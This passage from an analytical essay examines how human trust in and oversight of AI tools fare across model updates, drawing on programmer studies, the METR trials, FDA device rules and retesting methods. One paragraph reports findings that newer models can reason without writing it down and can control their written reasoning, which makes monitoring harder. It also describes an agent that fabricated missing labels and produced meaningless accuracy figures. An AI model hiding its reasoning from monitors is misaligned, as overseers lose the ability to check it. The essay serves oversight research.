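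Real models also have unexpected gaps, like the second model's gap in calculus. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group a range of tasks and let some of the consultants use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those who used it worked faster and better. The researchers also deliberately chose one business problem that looked no harder but that GPT-4 would get wrong. On that problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

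Both studies used models that are long out of date, and today's models would solve many of those problems. Neither study lasted long enough for anyone to learn well what the models could and couldn't do. A regular user might discover the model's weakness in calculus within weeks and write it down for everyone else, but the next version may have fixed that weakness and introduced another where the user has no reason to look.

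Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and others in which one badly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones, a "one bad apple" effect. A poor release could therefore drive users away from a good one.

### What programmers do as they gain experience

The largest body of evidence on how delegation to AI changes with practice comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user had told it not to. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the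 work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve every step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The company also found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that the models could already handle more independence than people gave them.

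The smooth growth suggests that users did not rebuild their trust from nothing with each version. But it describes only the longest turns, which shortened slightly after mid-January. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. Where trust did carry over, users may have judged correctly that the new model resembled the old one, or they may not have noticed the change.

The rise in automatic approval also has less flattering explanations. People may stop checking because nothing has gone wrong so far, as the recruiters and shuttle engineers may have done. The rate could also rise without anyone learning anything, if users who approve everything are more likely to keep using the product. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything from the start and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share who approve everything rises from 20% among new users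 to 40% (20 of 50) among experienced ones.

Anthropic itself raises other doubts. Users had to approve each action by default, so some of the rise may just reflect people getting round to changing that setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Programmers can also test code by running it, while doctors and lawyers usually cannot test advice that way. The company sells the agent and used the results to argue that regulators should not make people approve every action. Its figures may be accurate, but they don't show whether users approved the right things.

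Six months later the company published evidence that they often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through the session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

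The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at stake. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan is a single decision that deserves thought, while permission requests arrive by the dozen and are nearly all harmless. Users get into the habit of approving them, much as doctors learn to dismiss drug warnings.

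For beginners, these results undermine the idea that approving each step amounts to supervision. They are weaker evidence about experienced users who interrupt the agent, because the experiment did not test interruptions. Anthropic then made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. A programmer who had spent the winter learning when to let the agent run unwatched now needed to know what the check tends to miss. The agent's model had changed too. Anthropic's February study mentions Opus 4.6, and by August the company was reporting tests of Opus 5.

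### Whether people can tell how much the machine helps

Programmers can misjudge even whether a model saves them time, which should be easier to notice than its error rate. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how AI affected developers' speed. The study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with it, though the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

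The developers had finished the tasks themselves and knew roughly how long each had taken, but they had nothing to compare those times with. A developer does each task once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way, much as a bail judge never sees what a detained defendant would have done if released.

The result soon went out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). For the newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4% (range 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks the real reduction was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they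 had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

If AI saves 5% of the time on six of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other four, the average saving is 23%. But if developers withhold those four, the experiment measures a saving of only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. It now considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

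This is a problem for anyone who wants to set thresholds by measurement, because a written threshold starts from a human baseline and the humans here would no longer provide one. Hospitals could have the same difficulty once a generation of radiologists has never read a scan unaided. A manager who had learned from the first trial that AI slows good programmers down would also have been relying on an outdated finding within a year, even though it came from a randomised experiment rather than intuition.

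Asking people is easier, but their answers are hard to trust. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

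Early results from METR suggest that newer models may well save more time than older ones. They come from a programme, described by Anthropic (2026), that lets outside researchers study how people use Claude. The comparison relies on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would have taken without it, though these did correlate with real completion times from an earlier study. A Stanford team in the programme found that over half of the conversations it studied involved people handing over work that affects others or is hard to undo. People evidently delegate things that matter without waiting for good estimates.

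### Knowledge that survives a new model

Some of what an experienced user knows isn't about the machine. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists use the same AI agent on a test that a large American company had used for hiring. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left.

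When asked to do the whole job at once, the agent made up the missing information from the data and then predicted it from the same data. It might mark everyone with few meetings as having left, then find that people with few meetings tend to leave. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Fifteen participants produced a working model, and 11 of those models contained this mistake.

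In a study of 20 participants by Ma and colleagues, those who knew more about data science more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they finished less in the time allowed. Participants who delegated more finished more, but were also more likely to hand in something invalid. Those who trusted the agent felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to what they did. Because the sample was small, Ma and colleagues treat all of these findings as a source of hypotheses.

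If the pattern holds, knowledge of the work transfers to a new model better than knowledge of the machine does. A data scientist who can spot a model predicting something from itself keeps nearly all of that skill when the model changes, because this is a mistake whichever model makes it. Knowing that a particular version tends to make the mistake is much less useful after the next release. In the earlier arithmetic, r may be close to 100% for knowledge of the work and far lower for knowledge of the machine.

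People who know the work less well seem more likely to misjudge the machine. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of professional tasks in which trust in AI agents rose more among less skilled workers after they used them. The best quarter of workers, using the agent, beat the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, compared with only 27% for the weakest quarter. The researchers judged skill from the same results, which exaggerates the contrast.

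People still have to learn the work itself, and heavy use of AI may hinder that. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which 52 developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. In a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved the junior lawyers' drafts more than the senior ones', but on a later task without AI the juniors showed no average gain. The evidence is mixed, since customer-support staff kept part of their improvement when their AI assistant was out of service. But an institution that lets new models do all the routine work could lose its knowledge of that work, which is the one kind of judgment that would remain useful after those models are replaced.

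Users also judge a model by cues, which can become unreliable when the model changes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a doctor or an automated monitor can read it for signs of trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties needed for such monitoring are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) has similar findings. As models improve, they can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training make them better at controlling what they do write. Both papers are mainly about monitoring AI agents, not about how a clinician reads an answer. Still, if someone learned on an older model that sound written reasoning means a sound answer, they should not assume the same of its successor.

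### Approving changes before they happen

American regulators of medical devices handle frequent updates through tests agreed in advance, rather than relying on anyone's feel for the machine. A manufacturer that significantly changed an approved device used to need a fresh approval. In 2022 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration approve some changes in advance, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on how this works for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and an assessment of the risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that fits it and passes the tests without seeking another approval.

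This suits a narrow tool, such as a sepsis alert that its maker wants to retrain every year on recent patients, because everyone can say in advance what should change and what should stay the same. It suits a general-purpose model much less well, because a new version behaves differently on thousands of tasks and its maker can't list the changes beforehand.

An advance plan also tests the machine without testing the people who rely on it. The update in Bansal and colleagues' example, which raised accuracy from 95% to 98%, would pass any plan that required only better overall accuracy. A good plan would set separate limits on errors for elderly patients and on new errors in general. Suppose an old version gets 80 of 2,000 test cases wrong and a new one gets 60 wrong, but 45 of the 60 are cases that the old one got right. The new version still gets 1,875 of the old version's 1,920 correct cases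 right, a compatibility score of about 98%. But if the 45 are all elderly patients whose results the doctors have stopped checking, the hospital should warn the doctors before it installs the update, or not install it.

Whoever writes the plan has to know to look at elderly patients. The doctors know this because they stopped checking the machine's results for that group. Their experience is useful here even if it doesn't hold for the new machine. Users can say where they rely on the current version without checking it, and the institution can test those cases first.

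### Retesting and fixed versions

An institution that can't see a developer's plans can still test each version when it arrives. If the hospital in the opening example has kept 3,000 old cases with known outcomes, it can run a new model on them in a few hours, and the 150 days no longer matter. The hospital should keep the cases private, since a model that has seen the answers in training will do deceptively well. The test will also cover only the kinds of case the hospital has already seen.

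Most institutions don't have 3,000 cases with known outcomes, but they could run the old and new versions side by side on recent work and read only the cases where the two differ. A clinician with 20 cases a day has 400 after 20 working days. If the versions disagree on 5% of them, she has 20 to read, and those are where her experience of the old version is most likely to mislead her. The method misses errors that both versions make. It also works badly for agents that carry out long tasks, because once the two versions take different steps, they are no longer in the same situation.

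Retesting can also fall behind. The figures Anthropic published in August included an outside comparison with a rival OpenAI product, tested in July. Anthropic noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of the relevant feature the week before publication, which could change the results. An institution also has to remember to retest. Some of the federal judges in the AI survey had no official policy, and so none that called for retesting after an update.

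A rule for supervising machines need not change every time the machine does. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) simulated a process with several specialised stages and too few people to review them all. Review improved both the people and the AI over time, so the best place to put the reviewers kept moving. A simple, fixed priority rule did almost as well as the best possible adaptive policy because it still reassigned reviewers as the people and the AI improved. A hospital could adopt a similar standing rule, such as starting every new version with full review and removing it only for the kinds of case where measured errors are low.

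The simulation assumes that someone measures those errors sensibly, but Heydari points out that comparing results with and without AI can mislead. Suppose people with AI score 90 and people without it score 80, and some years later the scores are 85 and 70. Results with AI have got worse, but its benefit appears to have grown from 10 points to 15 because unaided skill has declined faster. A hospital that tracked only the difference would take this as a reason to delegate more.

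A hospital's simplest response to rapid change is to ask its vendor to keep one version running until the staff know it well. If the hospital adopted only every fourth release, each version would last 160 working days, and the clinician in the opening example would see 3,200 cases with it. But she would not reach her 3,000th clean case until day 150, leaving only ten days to use the result before the version changed.

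Keeping an old version also means keeping its errors. Suppose the old version makes errors in 0.5% of cases and the newest in 0.3%. If the clinician stays with the old version for an extra 120 working days, patients will face about five additional errors over 2,400 cases. The delay may be justified if a new version could fail in some way that nobody expects, but it may not be if the hospital has already tested the new version properly. The old version may also not remain usable, because vendors eventually withdraw old models and an old version may lack protection against newly discovered attacks.

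An institution can instead delegate only the tasks for which it can gather enough evidence before the version changes. With 800 cases per version, the clinician can justify delegating tasks for which an error rate of 0.4% is acceptable, such as drafting routine letters or sorting a queue that someone will read anyway. If even one serious error in 1,000 is too many, her own experience with the current version can't be enough, however well she knows it.
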